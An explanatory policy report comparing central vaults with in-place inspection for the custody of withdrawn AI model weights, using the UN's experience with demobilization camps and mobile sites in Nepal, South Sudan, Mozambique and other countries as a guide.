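# Central sites or visiting teams for withdrawn AI model weights: a comparison with UN demobilization

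## Withdrawn model weights and the two UN ways of demobilizing fighters

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. When a company withdraws a model, the weights usually stay on its storage systems, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model again. Somebody therefore has to guard the files and check that they are intact and that no copies have ended up elsewhere. Eventually, somebody must also return the model to use, keep storing it, or destroy it.

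The United Nations (UN) has worked on a similar problem for more than three decades. When a war ends, the fighters remain, along with their weapons and commanders. The UN has used two methods to return fighters to civilian life. It can gather them at camps equipped for the purpose, or send a team to process them near where they already are. Withdrawn model weights present a similar choice between moving the files to a guarded central site and sending inspectors to where the files are kept.

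### What weights are and how much room they take

To run a large AI model, a computer turns the user's text or image into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the results into an answer. The weights start out close to random. During training, a program repeatedly measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND, an American research organization, counted every parameter learned this way as a weight.

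The software that applies the weights is short compared with the weights themselves, which hold most of what the developer paid for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the company keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even so, the files are small. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. One trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, and hard drives that hold 20 terabytes or more are widely available. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's description of its own model, gives a count of 2.8 trillion parameters, but Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release that the download is only 1.56 terabytes. The model is stored in a compact format that uses four bits per weight, which the computing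 vendor Yotta Labs (2026) identified as MXFP4. Four bits per weight would come to 1.4 terabytes, and the remainder is probably scaling factors and some parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely. At two bytes per weight, a common precision, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes and still fit on one drive.

Twenty models of that larger size would need about 112 terabytes, which a single storage server can hold, so floor space does not favor either design. Running such a model, however, takes a cluster of specialized chips.

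Digital copies are exact, so nobody can tell a copied weight file from the original by inspecting it. A custodian (the body responsible for holding withdrawn weights or their keys) can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. An inspector who gets the same hash in June as in January knows that the file is unaltered, but not how many other copies exist. A different hash doesn't prove that the model is different, because saving the same weights at lower precision changes the hash but barely changes how the model behaves.

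If a model's weights are encrypted, a custodian can also make them unusable by destroying every copy of the key, the short secret number needed to read them. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure.

### Why withdrawal leaves the weights in existence

Developers routinely retire models. *Model deprecations*, the schedule Anthropic keeps for customers of its Claude models, lists four stages: active, legacy (no further updates), deprecated (still working, with a retirement date set or to come) and retired (requests return an error). Anthropic retired twenty model versions between November 2024 and the end of November 2026.

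Retirement in this sense ends access to the model but does not require anyone to delete its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that old models must be retired because the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in line with the number on offer, while preserving the weights is "a small and low-cost first step". According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model was the first to go through the full process, and the company retired it on January 5, 2026. The 2025 commitment does not specify where the weights are stored, who may open them, or how an outsider could check that they are being kept.

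A model can also be retired from Anthropic's own service and remain available elsewhere, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. A working copy of the weights must exist wherever the model still runs. In this report, "withdrawn weights" means weights that still exist for a model its developer no longer offers or never released.

A custodian has few options once a developer has posted weights for download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Hosting sites can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or reposted. Guarding the developer's own copy therefore protects very little.

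Unpublished weights could be stolen. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and run it without any of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This offers little reassurance, because a state that had stolen a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and they also warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Retiring a model does not make its weights harder to steal, and a company may give less attention to a model that no longer earns money.

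### Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration

The UN's term for returning fighters to civilian life is disarmament, demobilization and reintegration, or DDR. The work began in Central America in 1989 and has since reached more than 30 countries, according to a 2025 UN bulletin. In 2006 the UN issued the Integrated DDR Standards (IDDRS), a set of modules for the people who plan and run these programs. According to the UN's *The IDDRS*, 27 UN entities developed the standards jointly. Module 4.20 covers demobilization.

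The official definitions appear in United Nations' *2.10 The UN Approach to DDR*, which the UN revised in 2019, and they go back to a note by the Secretary-General from May 2005:

- Disarmament is the collection, documentation, control and disposal of weapons and ammunition, from fighters and often from civilians as well.
- Demobilization is the "formal and controlled discharge" of active fighters from an armed force or group. Staff first process them at a site. Then comes reinsertion, short-term help such as food, clothes, shelter or training, which can last up to a year.
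- Reintegration is the process by which former fighters acquire civilian status and gain lasting work and income. It happens mostly in local communities and has no fixed end.

UN military observers still learn DDR under these three headings, as the training lesson United Nations' *Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR)* (2025) shows.

Much of the work at a demobilization site is clerical. Under the current UN module, *4.20 Demobilization* (February 2021), staff first establish who is eligible. They may ask a candidate where particular battles took place or who the group's senior members were, because the benefits attract people who never fought. They also enter names, ages and contact details in a case management system, carry out health checks, hold briefings, and give each person a document that proves the discharge. In the original version of the module (August 2006), the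 UN called screening and registration "the single most important activity" of this stage. That priority applies to model weights more easily than most of the program does, because nobody can guard or inspect a file that is missing from the register.

The UN does not expect a DDR program to work everywhere. It names four preconditions in the United Nations module of 2019:

- a signed ceasefire or peace agreement that provides the framework;
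- trust in the peace process;
- willingness of the warring parties to take part;
- a minimum guarantee of security.

Many current conflicts lack one or more of these preconditions, and the UN no longer thinks of DDR only as a fixed national sequence. In those conflicts, its staff can use other tools, such as projects to reduce violence in a community and support for individuals who leave an armed group while the fighting continues.

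Participation is voluntary, both for armed groups and for their individual members. However, the United Nations acknowledged in 2021 that commanders or national authorities can order soldiers in an organized hierarchy to demobilize, so the decision may not be the soldier's own. The soldier's participation in the rest of the program must still be voluntary.

### Encampment and mobile sites

The 2006 module describes two methods of demobilization. In the semi-permanent method, which the UN then called encampment, planners build or fit out a camp, bring the fighters to it and process them there. The UN recommended modular camps for up to 600 people and stays of between one week and a month. It also told planners not to open a camp before the later stages of the program were ready. Gathering fighters in this way is now usually called cantonment.

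In the mobile method, a team goes to the fighters and works without permanent structures. The United Nations considered it particularly suitable for small groups already in one place, such as a barracks, and thought it worked best with disciplined units that were willing to disband. It could also be the better choice for fighters who already lived in the communities where they would settle, since they did not have to be transported to a center and back. It could also suit scattered groups in which only some members wanted to leave, because a nearby site made it easier for them to come in.

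As early as 2006, the United Nations wrote that demobilizing fighters in camps, rather than through mobile teams, was "no longer considered standard practice", though planners could still choose it. Where security allowed, it wanted fighters to be demobilized in the communities where they were settling. Planners had to consider how long ago the fighting had ended, whether the fighters were already home, whether security made a camp necessary, and whether there was money to build one. Very roughly, a camp made people easier to count and supervise, but a mobile team cost less and could adapt faster.

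In 2021 the UN renamed both methods. Encampment became "cantonment", and the alternative became the "temporary demobilization site", which uses existing facilities such as an old school, a warehouse or, where local people support the program, even a football field. The team tells fighters to report to a given place within a given period and may be able to process each of them in one or two days. The UN text still uses the word "mobile" for disarmament sites.

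The older term, "mobile", emphasizes a team that travels, while the newer one, "temporary", emphasizes a borrowed building a short trip away for the fighters. In both versions, the team comes to the area and nobody builds a camp. "Mobile" better describes the counterpart for AI files, because the inspectors would do the traveling. In 2021 the United Nations set no default between the two approaches. It said that cantonment had long been standard practice and that temporary sites "may also be appropriate", and it left the choice to depend on each country's circumstances.

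### The counterparts for model weights

A central vault corresponds to cantonment. The custodian moves withdrawn weights to one or a few purpose-built, guarded sites and keeps them there. In-place holding corresponds to mobile demobilization. The files stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and a visiting team registers them, seals the storage, returns to check it, and later erases the files if that is the decision.

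A vault is feasible, whether or not it is wise, because weights are discrete digital objects that can be stored on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Under either design, a company that hands over or seals a model's weights still knows how it built them, and with enough computing power it could train something similar.

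This report introduces the comparison between fighters and model weights. The UN wrote its demobilization standards for people, and no published proposal appears to apply them to weights. The argument for trying this is that the UN has decades of experience collecting, registering and releasing something dangerous and widely scattered, while there is hardly any record of long-term custody of withdrawn AI models. The argument against it is that fighters have wills, families and grievances and, unlike weights, can't be copied.

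So each UN lesson has to be checked separately, to see whether its cause is also present with files. The UN warns, for example, that a camp becomes a known, fixed concentration of former adversaries. A vault would likewise be a known, fixed concentration of models worth stealing, so the warning plausibly holds. The UN also warns that fighters feel the psychological effects of demobilization less clearly without a camp, but this has no obvious meaning for a file on a disk.

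Holding withdrawn weights involves six steps: finding the copies and deciding which are worth guarding, storing them, dividing the encryption keys so that no single person can open the files, auditing what is in storage, governing and paying for the arrangement, and ending the holding. The two designs have to be compared at each step separately, because a vault could be the safest place to keep files and still not help anyone find them.

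## What happened at cantonment and mobile sites

### The UN's lists, limits and questions

In its 2021 module on demobilization, the United Nations listed six advantages and thirteen disadvantages of cantonment, and six advantages and three disadvantages of temporary sites. The module didn't weight the entries or cite evidence for them, and several overlap, so a planner can't choose a method by counting them.

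The advantages of a camp are mostly administrative. It can take large numbers of fighters, and staff can register, screen and brief people more easily in one place. Planners can work out in advance what supplies they will need and stockpile them. An armed group can show its commitment to the peace by entering a camp, and the stay can help its members adjust to their change of status. Organizers can also release people in phases, which gives communities time to absorb them.

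The disadvantages cover more ground, and some of them (cost, for instance) would apply to files as well as people:

- Camps are expensive to build and maintain, and they don't suit armed groups whose members live in ordinary communities.
- Disorderly entry can lead to security incidents. The camp becomes a known, fixed concentration of former or potential enemies, and it can become a target for political discontent. Active armed groups may come to take back members who have left. Women need separate areas and may be in danger.
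- People who never fought may pose as fighters, local people may come looking for food and supplies, and nearby communities may object to the site.
- Fighters may feel that they have lost their freedom.
- If later stages of the program run late, the camp may become permanent, or a place of unrest and crime.

Temporary sites cost less, which leaves more money for helping people afterwards, and they do not reproduce the military hierarchy. They may also pose less of a security risk and allow the community to be more involved, and the community keeps any school or warehouse that the program repairs. But staff find it harder to offer the full range of services, fighters feel the psychological effects less clearly, and the operation depends more on fighters' willingness to take part.

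The UN had viewed camps more favorably in 2006, when it listed seven advantages and ten disadvantages. The first advantage was security, provided that somebody controlled the group and enough capable peacekeepers were present. In 2021 the UN dropped that advantage and added four disadvantages, including the forcible retrieval of former members and unrest during delays. It did not explain the changes, but what happened at several of the camps described below would have justified them.

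The 2021 module kept the limits of 600 people per site and one month per stay. Planners who need to work faster can build two sites at once under the same management. The United Nations acknowledged that small sites are easier to run and secure, but that operating many at once scatters staff and supplies.

Planners also have ten questions to consider before they choose, though the UN supplied no rule for combining the answers. Some carry over from 2006, such as whether the fighters are already home and whether there is money for a camp. Others are whether fighters will report as units with their commanders or one by one after leaving a group that is still active, whether that group might retaliate against them, and whether gathering any one group would create risks of its own. Planners must also check whether the peace agreement or national policy already mentions sites, and whether a camp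 would help to build confidence. The remaining practical questions are whether disarmament is taking place at a fixed or a mobile site, whether reception, disarmament and demobilization can share a location, whether existing buildings would do, and how long construction would take.

### Camps that lasted too long

The United Nations' *Lessons Learned from Cantonment Exercises within DDR Processes*, an informal discussion document (a "non-paper"), describes camps in six countries. UN staff wrote it in response to a 2021 Security Council resolution that added cantonment to the mandate of the peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic. It includes advice for the COVID-19 pandemic, so its remarks about the "current" situation probably refer to late 2021 or 2022.

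Nepal is the UN staff's clearest example of the risks of cantonment. After the government signed a peace agreement with Maoist insurgents in 2006, 23,000 fighters moved into seven camps. Their weapons went into locked containers inside the same camps, and nobody removed or destroyed them. The fighters had full board, basic utilities and a monthly stipend from the government, and many preferred this to moving on. A political stalemate followed and lasted for years. The UN staff also say that camps of this kind give an attacker a concentrated target and let the military group inside consolidate and train.

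The containers separated fighters from their weapons but kept the weapons close by. This can be acceptable for a few weeks, because neither side has to surrender its means of defense before it trusts the other. Over several years, it depends on the restraint of the people living next to the containers. The camps failed to move people into civilian life, though they did not fail as a ceasefire measure, since Nepal did not return to civil war. Nepal's experience supports the UN's 2021 advice to keep conditions in camps equivalent to those in civilian life so that people are less reluctant to leave.

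South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement called for forces to gather in camps for registration, screening and either demobilization or reorganization into a national army. The parties expected this to take several months, but it went on for more than three years. Donors were reluctant to pay because an earlier program had gone badly. The United Nations cited reports that some fighters starved to death, and said that shortages of food, water, shelter and medicine drove most of the soldiers back to their villages. The transitional government then had to call them back for screening. Camps are supposed to make people easier to count, but they lose that advantage when most people leave.

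Some people leave camps even when there is enough food. UN staff noted that women and girls sometimes leave after a few days because the housing is unsafe or there are too few hygiene and health supplies. A register made on arrival would then still list people the program no longer reaches.

Burundi's transitional government signed ceasefires with several armed groups in 2002 and began cantonment too early, in 2003, before there was a final peace agreement or a plan for the rest of the program. Fighters stayed in the camps for long periods with nowhere to go next, basic services suffered, and some camps came under military attack.

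In all three countries, fighters entered the camps before anyone had settled how they would leave. Fighters stayed in Nepal's camps because conditions were good and left South Sudan's because conditions were bad, so better food or housing would not have solved the problem. The rule that a camp should not open until the next stage is ready addresses it directly. The one-month limit is harder to enforce, because a program can't close a camp after a month if it has nowhere to send the people in it.

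### Badly placed camps and empty ones

The Democratic Republic of the Congo deliberately chose sites thousands of kilometers from the fighting in the east, to keep fighters out of its reach. By March 2016, UN contractors had repaired two transit centers, at Kamina in the south and Kitona in the west. Fighters had to be flown in and later flown home. Living conditions were extremely poor. The centers also stood next to army camps, where some residents faced degrading treatment, abuse and recruitment into militias or the army. The UN peacekeeping mission eventually withdrew its support, and conditions deteriorated further.

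Distance protected the fighters from the armed groups they had left but made them dependent on whoever controlled the neighboring land. The UN ran a separate program for foreign fighters, with six camps around Sake in the east, where staff vetted people before sending them home. UN staff reported no similar problems at those camps, but their account of them is only a few lines long.

In South Sudan's first program, from 2011 to 2013, the government planned one site in each of the country's ten states and chose locations it wanted to use later as army barracks or training grounds. The locations were hard to reach, and one had no drinking water. The government also insisted on solid buildings instead of tents, which raised the cost. When war broke out in 2013, three sites were at least partly finished and only a pilot program had been run. Opponents of demobilization later cited the expense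 to argue against any further program, which is one reason the camps of 2018 were short of money.

The UN mission tried to win over people living near three of the sites by building what they asked for, including schools, marketplaces and, at Mapel, a prison. Early impressions were favorable, but the program ended before anyone could measure the effect. Mapel also had enough land for a sample farm, so staff could have taught agriculture and other trades in one place. This is a benefit of a large permanent site if people get to use it.

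In Mali, the UN mission built eight semi-permanent camps at about 1 million dollars each. No fighters had used them when the UN staff wrote their paper. The dispute that led to them had begun with a demand by the government that the separatist movement MNLA disarm completely before negotiations. The movement refused. Negotiators then looked at four arrangements of increasing lightness:

1. camps provided by the UN, with the weapons in storage;
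2. regrouping and monitoring in designated areas;
3. temporary assembly for registration, with weapons stored at agreed locations;
4. restrictions on movement, with fighters remaining where they already were.

The process began with the third and fourth, and it was meant to help Mali hold its presidential election in July 2013. As the government made political concessions, it pressed harder for full camps, and the 2015 Algiers peace agreement made cantonment a key step. The parties later decided to start with a faster scheme, which used four sites provided by the government, to bring former fighters into the national forces.

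The United Nations nevertheless considered the empty camps politically useful because building them kept the negotiations moving, gave the mission some leverage, bought time for planning and removed the parties' excuse that the UN was not supporting the process. Eight million dollars is arguably a modest price for those benefits, but the UN was judging camps it had built itself, and nobody knows how the talks would have gone without them. Mali's military government ended the Algiers agreement in January 2024, so any benefit was temporary. The lighter arrangements of 2013 may be the more useful precedent, since they allowed people who refused to enter a camp to accept some control over their movements and weapons.

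### Colombia's separate weapons sites

Colombia invested heavily in its program, and UN staff considered its cantonment well planned. The FARC guerrillas and the UN chose the camp locations together. National police and soldiers guarded the perimeter, and some FARC members guarded the inside and were the last to give up their weapons. The fighters handed in their weapons at locations separate from the camps. After some hesitation, the parties let the UN verify the process alone.

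The division of tasks is important in the comparison with Nepal. The government's forces controlled the outside of the camp but not daily life inside it, and neither side had to rely on the other's account of the weapons. The United Nations generally recommended separating the two kinds of site. Where fighters arrived armed, it wanted a protected waiting area and the weapons moved quickly to safe storage a reasonable distance away.

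Even so, housing and food arrived late, which initially damaged the fighters' trust in the government. Some of the sites were accessible only by air for much of the year. Nobody carried out a risk or security assessment, and in some cases attackers killed people who had demobilized. The 2021 module calls for such an assessment, which is one of the cheaper parts of a demobilization program, so Colombia's omission is hard to excuse on grounds of cost.

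### The case for working without camps

Sami Faltas argued for decentralized programs in *DDR without Camps*, a chapter he wrote in 2005 for the Bonn International Center for Conversion, a German research institute. The United Nations drew on the chapter for a remark by Kelvin Ong, who headed the UN's DDR section. Ong said in 2004 that, as a former soldier, he worried about assembling large numbers of nervous people. Better food or fences would not remove that worry, because it was about the gathering itself.

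The later UN paper explains that drawing many armed people to one place can spread instability from one region to another, and that mobile teams avoid such gatherings. Reintegration also generally works better in small groups close to home, so a distant camp adds a journey without bringing people nearer to where the program will help them.

Cost is another argument for mobile teams. A camp needs most of its money before the first fighter arrives, for construction, equipment, water and access roads. The UN staff thought this spending was worthwhile only if large numbers of fighters passed through over a long period. Whoever funds the camp must then support people for as long as they stay, and sometimes maintain the site while it is empty. Organizers can plan and fund each mobile team visit separately, so if the peace process stalls, they haven't already paid for later visits.

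These are good reasons, but the UN paper gives six accounts of camps and no case study of a mobile program. Critics of camps can cite real failures, but the paper presents mobile demobilization mainly as a plan. Mozambique and the Central African Republic provide at least a partial record of how it worked in practice.

### Base by base in Mozambique

Renamo, Mozambique's main opposition party and a former rebel army, still had fighters at 16 bases when it signed the Maputo Accord with the government in August 2019. The two sides closed the bases one by one. *Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration*, a page by the secretariat that supported the process, describes "specially designed Assembly Areas" where fighters registered, gave up their weapons, attended briefings and discussed their plans with staff. They then went home or settled elsewhere.

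This was a hybrid in which fighters gathered at prepared sites, but in groups as each base came up for closure rather than all together in a few large camps. In total, 5,221 people passed through the program, an average of about 326 per base, well below the UN's limit of 600.

The secretariat's running account on the Maputo Accord website gives these totals, with the 2022 figure calculated from its annual numbers:

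| By the end of | Bases closed | Fighters demobilized |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 6 | 1,490 |
| 2021 | 11 | 3,267 |
| 2022 | 15 | 4,874 |
| June 2023 | 16 | 5,221 |

Registration began in July 2019, before the final agreement, to build trust. Renamo submitted a list of 5,211 names, but only a handful of those listed demobilized before the election that October, according to *Demobilization*, a record kept by the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame project that tracks peace agreements. Work then stopped until June 2020. The project put the number demobilized by the end of that year at 1,511, slightly above the secretariat's figure, and rated implementation as minimal in its *Disarmament* record.

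Mozambique banned public and private gatherings in late March 2020 because of the pandemic. The program's organizers redesigned their activities with advice from health officials and restarted on June 4. Working in small groups probably made the restart easier. The program had already stalled before the ban, so the pandemic does not explain the whole delay.

The final total exceeded Renamo's list by only ten, but this close match doesn't prove that the list was complete. The list was submitted in advance and probably influenced who could register, so a fighter whom the commanders had left off might not appear in either number. The weapons are even harder to assess. At the last base, Renamo's leader Ossufo Momade gave President Filipe Nyusi what he said was the movement's final weapon, an AK-47, according to *Mozambique peace process is ray of hope* (2023) in ADF, a magazine published by the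 US military's Africa Command. The ceremony had political value, but it could not show that no rifles remained hidden elsewhere.

The program also depended heavily on consent, as the UN's list of disadvantages suggests it would. A breakaway faction, the Renamo Military Junta, refused to join, although some of its members gave up their weapons in 2021. Its leader died in a clash with security forces that October, and the remaining members demobilized in December. Renamo itself kept its last base open longer than planned by refusing to cooperate, according to Mozambique Insights' *Renamo closes its last remaining military base* (2023). The government passed a decree in April 2023 giving pensions to eligible former fighters, and the base closed two months later. The timing suggests that the pensions helped but does not prove it.

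The program admitted 347 fighters at the closing ceremony on June 15, which the UN envoy called "a historic day" (United Nations, 2023). A single camp for 600 people, with each staying one month, could have processed everybody in about nine months. Mozambique took almost four years, so site capacity was probably not the main constraint. Political delays took up most of that time. A camp would have had to feed people through those delays. Renamo's fighters instead waited at their own bases with their weapons, which was cheaper for the program but put the country in more danger.

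Work remained after demobilization was complete. On the accord's sixth anniversary, the news site Club of Mozambique carried an organization's call for "a more effective and inclusive reintegration programme" that would cover political, social and security needs as well as economic ones.

### Small groups in the Central African Republic

In the Central African Republic, two armed groups that had abandoned a 2019 peace agreement returned to the peace process in April 2025. The national program, supported by the UN mission, then began work at Maloum, in the center of the country, and Koui, in the northwest. Fighters from one group, the UPC, came to Maloum 15 to 25 at a time. They handed over their weapons and went through medical checks, biometric registration and an assessment of whether they should join the national forces or return to civilian work.

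Between July 12 and the publication of ADF's account, more than 400 fighters disarmed and demobilized, most of them at Maloum. ADF reported that attacks on villages had decreased where the two groups had been active, and that nobody had recorded an incident attributable to the UPC around Maloum since its members began gathering there in mid-July. These results are encouraging, but they cover a short period during a ceasefire, which could have produced the same calm whatever the design of the site.

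Nationally, 5,540 fighters had disarmed, or 79 percent of the target of about 7,000 from the 14 groups that signed the 2019 agreement. The total includes people from earlier operations, so it is weak evidence about the small-group method at Maloum. Fighters also traveled to Maloum, a designated hub, so it was closer to the UN's temporary site than to a team that visits every armed group where it lives.

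### How far the record can be trusted

The evidence consists of practitioners' lessons, case histories and official progress reports. No controlled comparison of camps and mobile sites, using similar armed groups under similar peace agreements, appears to exist. Governments tend to build camps when there are many fighters or when the fighters face serious threats, and those programs would be difficult under any design. Part of the camps' poor reputation may therefore come from the wars that preceded them.

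The larger datasets do not yet solve this. Kaplan's (2024) *Reintegration Around the World* does not separate camps from mobile sites in its published results, and many entries in its data are missing. Using a broader definition than the UN's, Kaplan identified 149 DDR programs in 54 countries between 1953 and 2020, but he could find a formal evaluation for only 49. Services were late or never arrived in 33 programs, and significant re-recruitment into armed groups occurred in 23. He also noted that studies of single countries often contradict one another about whether DDR works.

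Some lessons are clear despite these weaknesses. Even without a control group, we can tell that flying fighters thousands of kilometers costs more than processing them nearby, and that people can't leave a camp for a program that doesn't exist. It is much less certain that mobile sites are safer. The UN wrote only that they "may" be less of a security risk, and the mobile sites with the best records were in places where the main leaders had already agreed to stop fighting.

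### When each method did well

The United Nations judged that camps worked best where one side had clearly won the war and the losers had to demobilize under the winner's control. Elsewhere, most armed groups associate a camp with defeat, and generous benefits persuade only some of their members to enter. This finding is awkward for a program that is supposed to be voluntary. It suggests that some camps succeeded because of the balance of power outside them, which another government could not reproduce by copying the layout.

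The UN staff also saw a use for camps when a government wanted to keep units together, for example to move them whole into the national army. Living together can help form a new unit, but it can also strengthen a chain of command that the program intends to break up, or unite rival factions into a stronger force. If fighters have defected from a group that is still active, a camp can protect them from revenge, but the organizers must then provide real security, possibly for a long time. In each case, the camp needs secure funding before it opens, a fixed limit on stays and somewhere for people to go afterwards. Of the six countries, Colombia came closest to meeting these conditions, but it still had trouble with food, housing and security.

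Mobile and temporary sites worked well when organizers knew where the fighters were and could reach them, and when leaders on both sides kept cooperating. Mozambique met these conditions for most of its fighters. The organizers had 16 known bases and a list of names, and the leaders of the two sides appeared together in public. Organizers could pause for months without maintaining a large camp. But they had no comparable way to reach the faction that rejected the agreement, or to close the last base before Renamo was ready.

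## Where the comparison between fighters and model files fails

Most of the problems in the UN's camps arose because people lived in them. Fighters walked out of camps in South Sudan and were slow to leave those in Nepal, but model files can't leave or refuse to leave on their own. Many entries on the UN's lists therefore describe problems that can't occur with model weights. Some entries still apply, and a few have the opposite implication for weights.

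### Which UN points still hold

| The UN's point about people and camps | For files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residents may feel they have lost their freedom | Vanishes | A file has no freedom to lose |
| Delays can lead to unrest and crime | Vanishes | Stored files do nothing while they wait |
| Residents need food, and local people come looking for it | Vanishes | Files need only storage |
| Families follow the fighters and may need their own camp | Vanishes | Files have no dependants |
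| A camp is a known, fixed target | Survives | Thieves know where the models are |
| Armed groups may come to retrieve former members | Survives | A developer or thief may want the model |
| Camps cost a lot to build | Survives | Secure buildings are expensive too |
| A camp may become permanent | Survives | Waiting is cheaper than deciding |
| People who never fought pose as fighters | Reverses | Developers gain by leaving models out |
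| Fighters already in their communities should stay there | Reverses | A developer can restart a model it still has |

Much of the UN's guidance on running a site is about the residents' needs. The UN advised planners to house families in a separate camp nearby if necessary, or arrange their transport home, and to supply food and water partly to keep fighters from turning to crime. It also warned that long delays could lead to mutinies. Stored model files raise none of these problems, which make up a good part of the UN's case against camps. The UN's doubts about cantonment are therefore only weak evidence against a vault.

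A vault is still a dangerous fixed target, because one successful break-in could expose every model inside, whereas a thief would need five break-ins to reach models left with five developers. But a fixed site is also easier to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a promising way to track every running copy of a model, which is to use strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data center and then monitor the center closely.

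Withdrawn model weights can be retrieved less visibly than fighters. An armed group that wants a former member back has to come to the camp and take that person, and guards at the gate would notice gunmen. They could easily miss a developer who recovers a model using an old password or a forgotten backup, or a thief who copies the weights and leaves the original in place.

Vaults and camps both cost money to build. After that, storing another model costs very little, while each additional fighter needs food and a bed. Camps became permanent when their residents had nowhere to go, but a vault could become permanent because storage is cheap and deciding whether to destroy a model is hard.

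Staff at demobilization camps have to turn away people who never fought. The United Nations noted that armed groups sometimes exaggerate their numbers to gain political weight, then recruit civilians to make up the difference. A developer gains nothing by registering an extra model but could gain a lot by leaving one out. Inspectors of model files would therefore spend less time rejecting false entries and more time looking for missing files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly says that declarations about computing must be complete as well as correct, with no undeclared clusters of chips.

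The advice to leave fighters in their communities reverses for model files, because a developer's servers are more like the commander's barracks than a fighter's home. At home, a fighter has family, neighbors and perhaps work, and is some distance from the old commanders. A model on its developer's servers is still with the company that can put it back into service. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) that the model was back by the following week.

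Two of Anthropic's models returned just as fast once the law allowed it. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, 2026, after a review in which Anthropic worked with the government. Access began to return on July 1, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These restorations were open and lawful, and quick access is useful when a company has retired a popular model, but it is a problem if the purpose of withdrawing a model is to stop its developer from using it.

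### Copying, upkeep and civilian life

Fighters who enter a camp are no longer in their villages, but moving a file to a vault means copying it there and deleting the original, and the vault's staff can't confirm the deletion. Shipping the developer's own drives would avoid the extra copy, but the staff still wouldn't know whether backups exist.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used a locked safe to explain the problem. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key gives up any chance of reading what is inside. Returning an encrypted file gives no such assurance, because the holder may have kept a copy and may get the key later. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, applied the same reasoning to storage companies, which can't prove that they have no secret backup because copying ordinary data is undetectable.

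Encryption reduces the risk but does not remove it, because someone may later leak the key or break the code, as Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*. All three papers look to quantum physics for a remedy, since nobody can, in general, copy a quantum state. That remedy comes too late for model weights, which developers train and store as ordinary data. Storing the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 download this way would also take more than 12 trillion qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), even at the best efficiency Chung and colleagues achieved, which approaches one bit of data per qubit.

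Copying a model may leave some trace outside the file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the size of the largest models makes unauthorized copying somewhat easier to detect than with smaller files. A network log might show a transfer of several terabytes. But someone must be monitoring the right connection at the time, and today's log can't rule out a copy made last year. A vault therefore controls only the copies that reach it. A visiting team works on the developer's premises, where other copies are most likely to be, though it may still miss them.

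Over a long enough period, a central vault could cost less than visiting teams, the opposite of what the UN found with camps. The UN limits stays in camps to one month to protect residents and budgets, but a file can be stored for ten years with little harm to people or budgets. A mobile team can finish demobilizing a fighter and never return, while a team that seals files in place has to keep visiting for as long as the files exist, so its costs accumulate. A vault also has the continuing cost of guards, but much of its cost comes at the start.

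DDR exists to return fighters to civilian life, but a model has no civilian life to return to. Claude Opus 3 may come closest. After retiring it, Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them on its behalf. The model still runs for the company that made it, so this is closer to light duty in the same army than to a discharge. The UN tells planners not to open a camp until the next stage is ready, but weights have no obvious next stage. A custodian would have to define one by deciding in advance what would lead to a model's restoration or destruction.

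### Whose consent counts

A stored model file can't agree to enter a vault, refuse, or change its mind later. Anthropic interviews models when it retires them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for standardized interviews and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic responded to both requests, but it did not commit to acting on models' preferences, and it later acknowledged that the interview setting can bias the answers. Recording a model's preferences falls well short of getting its consent. Whether a model has interests that matter morally is a separate question, and Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* expresses doubt that keeping the weights directly helps the model.

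A soldier whose commander orders demobilization can still refuse the rest of the DDR program. With model weights, only the developer can give or refuse the consent that DDR requires. The developer controls the files and employs the people who know where the backups are.

Existing inspection bodies similarly depend on consent. Ansari pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, works with the consent of the states concerned, and that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. A government can order a company within its jurisdiction to surrender files, but inspectors still have to find out where all the copies are. The United Nations found that armed groups are likely to give reliable information about their members and bases only when secrecy offers no strategic advantage. A developer whose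 rivals are keeping comparable models has a reason to keep such information secret.

Both designs need the developer's consent, but at different times. A vault requires one large concession, when the developer gives up the files. In-place holding requires a smaller concession at first, but the developer must then cooperate at every visit, and if it changes its mind in the third year, it still has the files.

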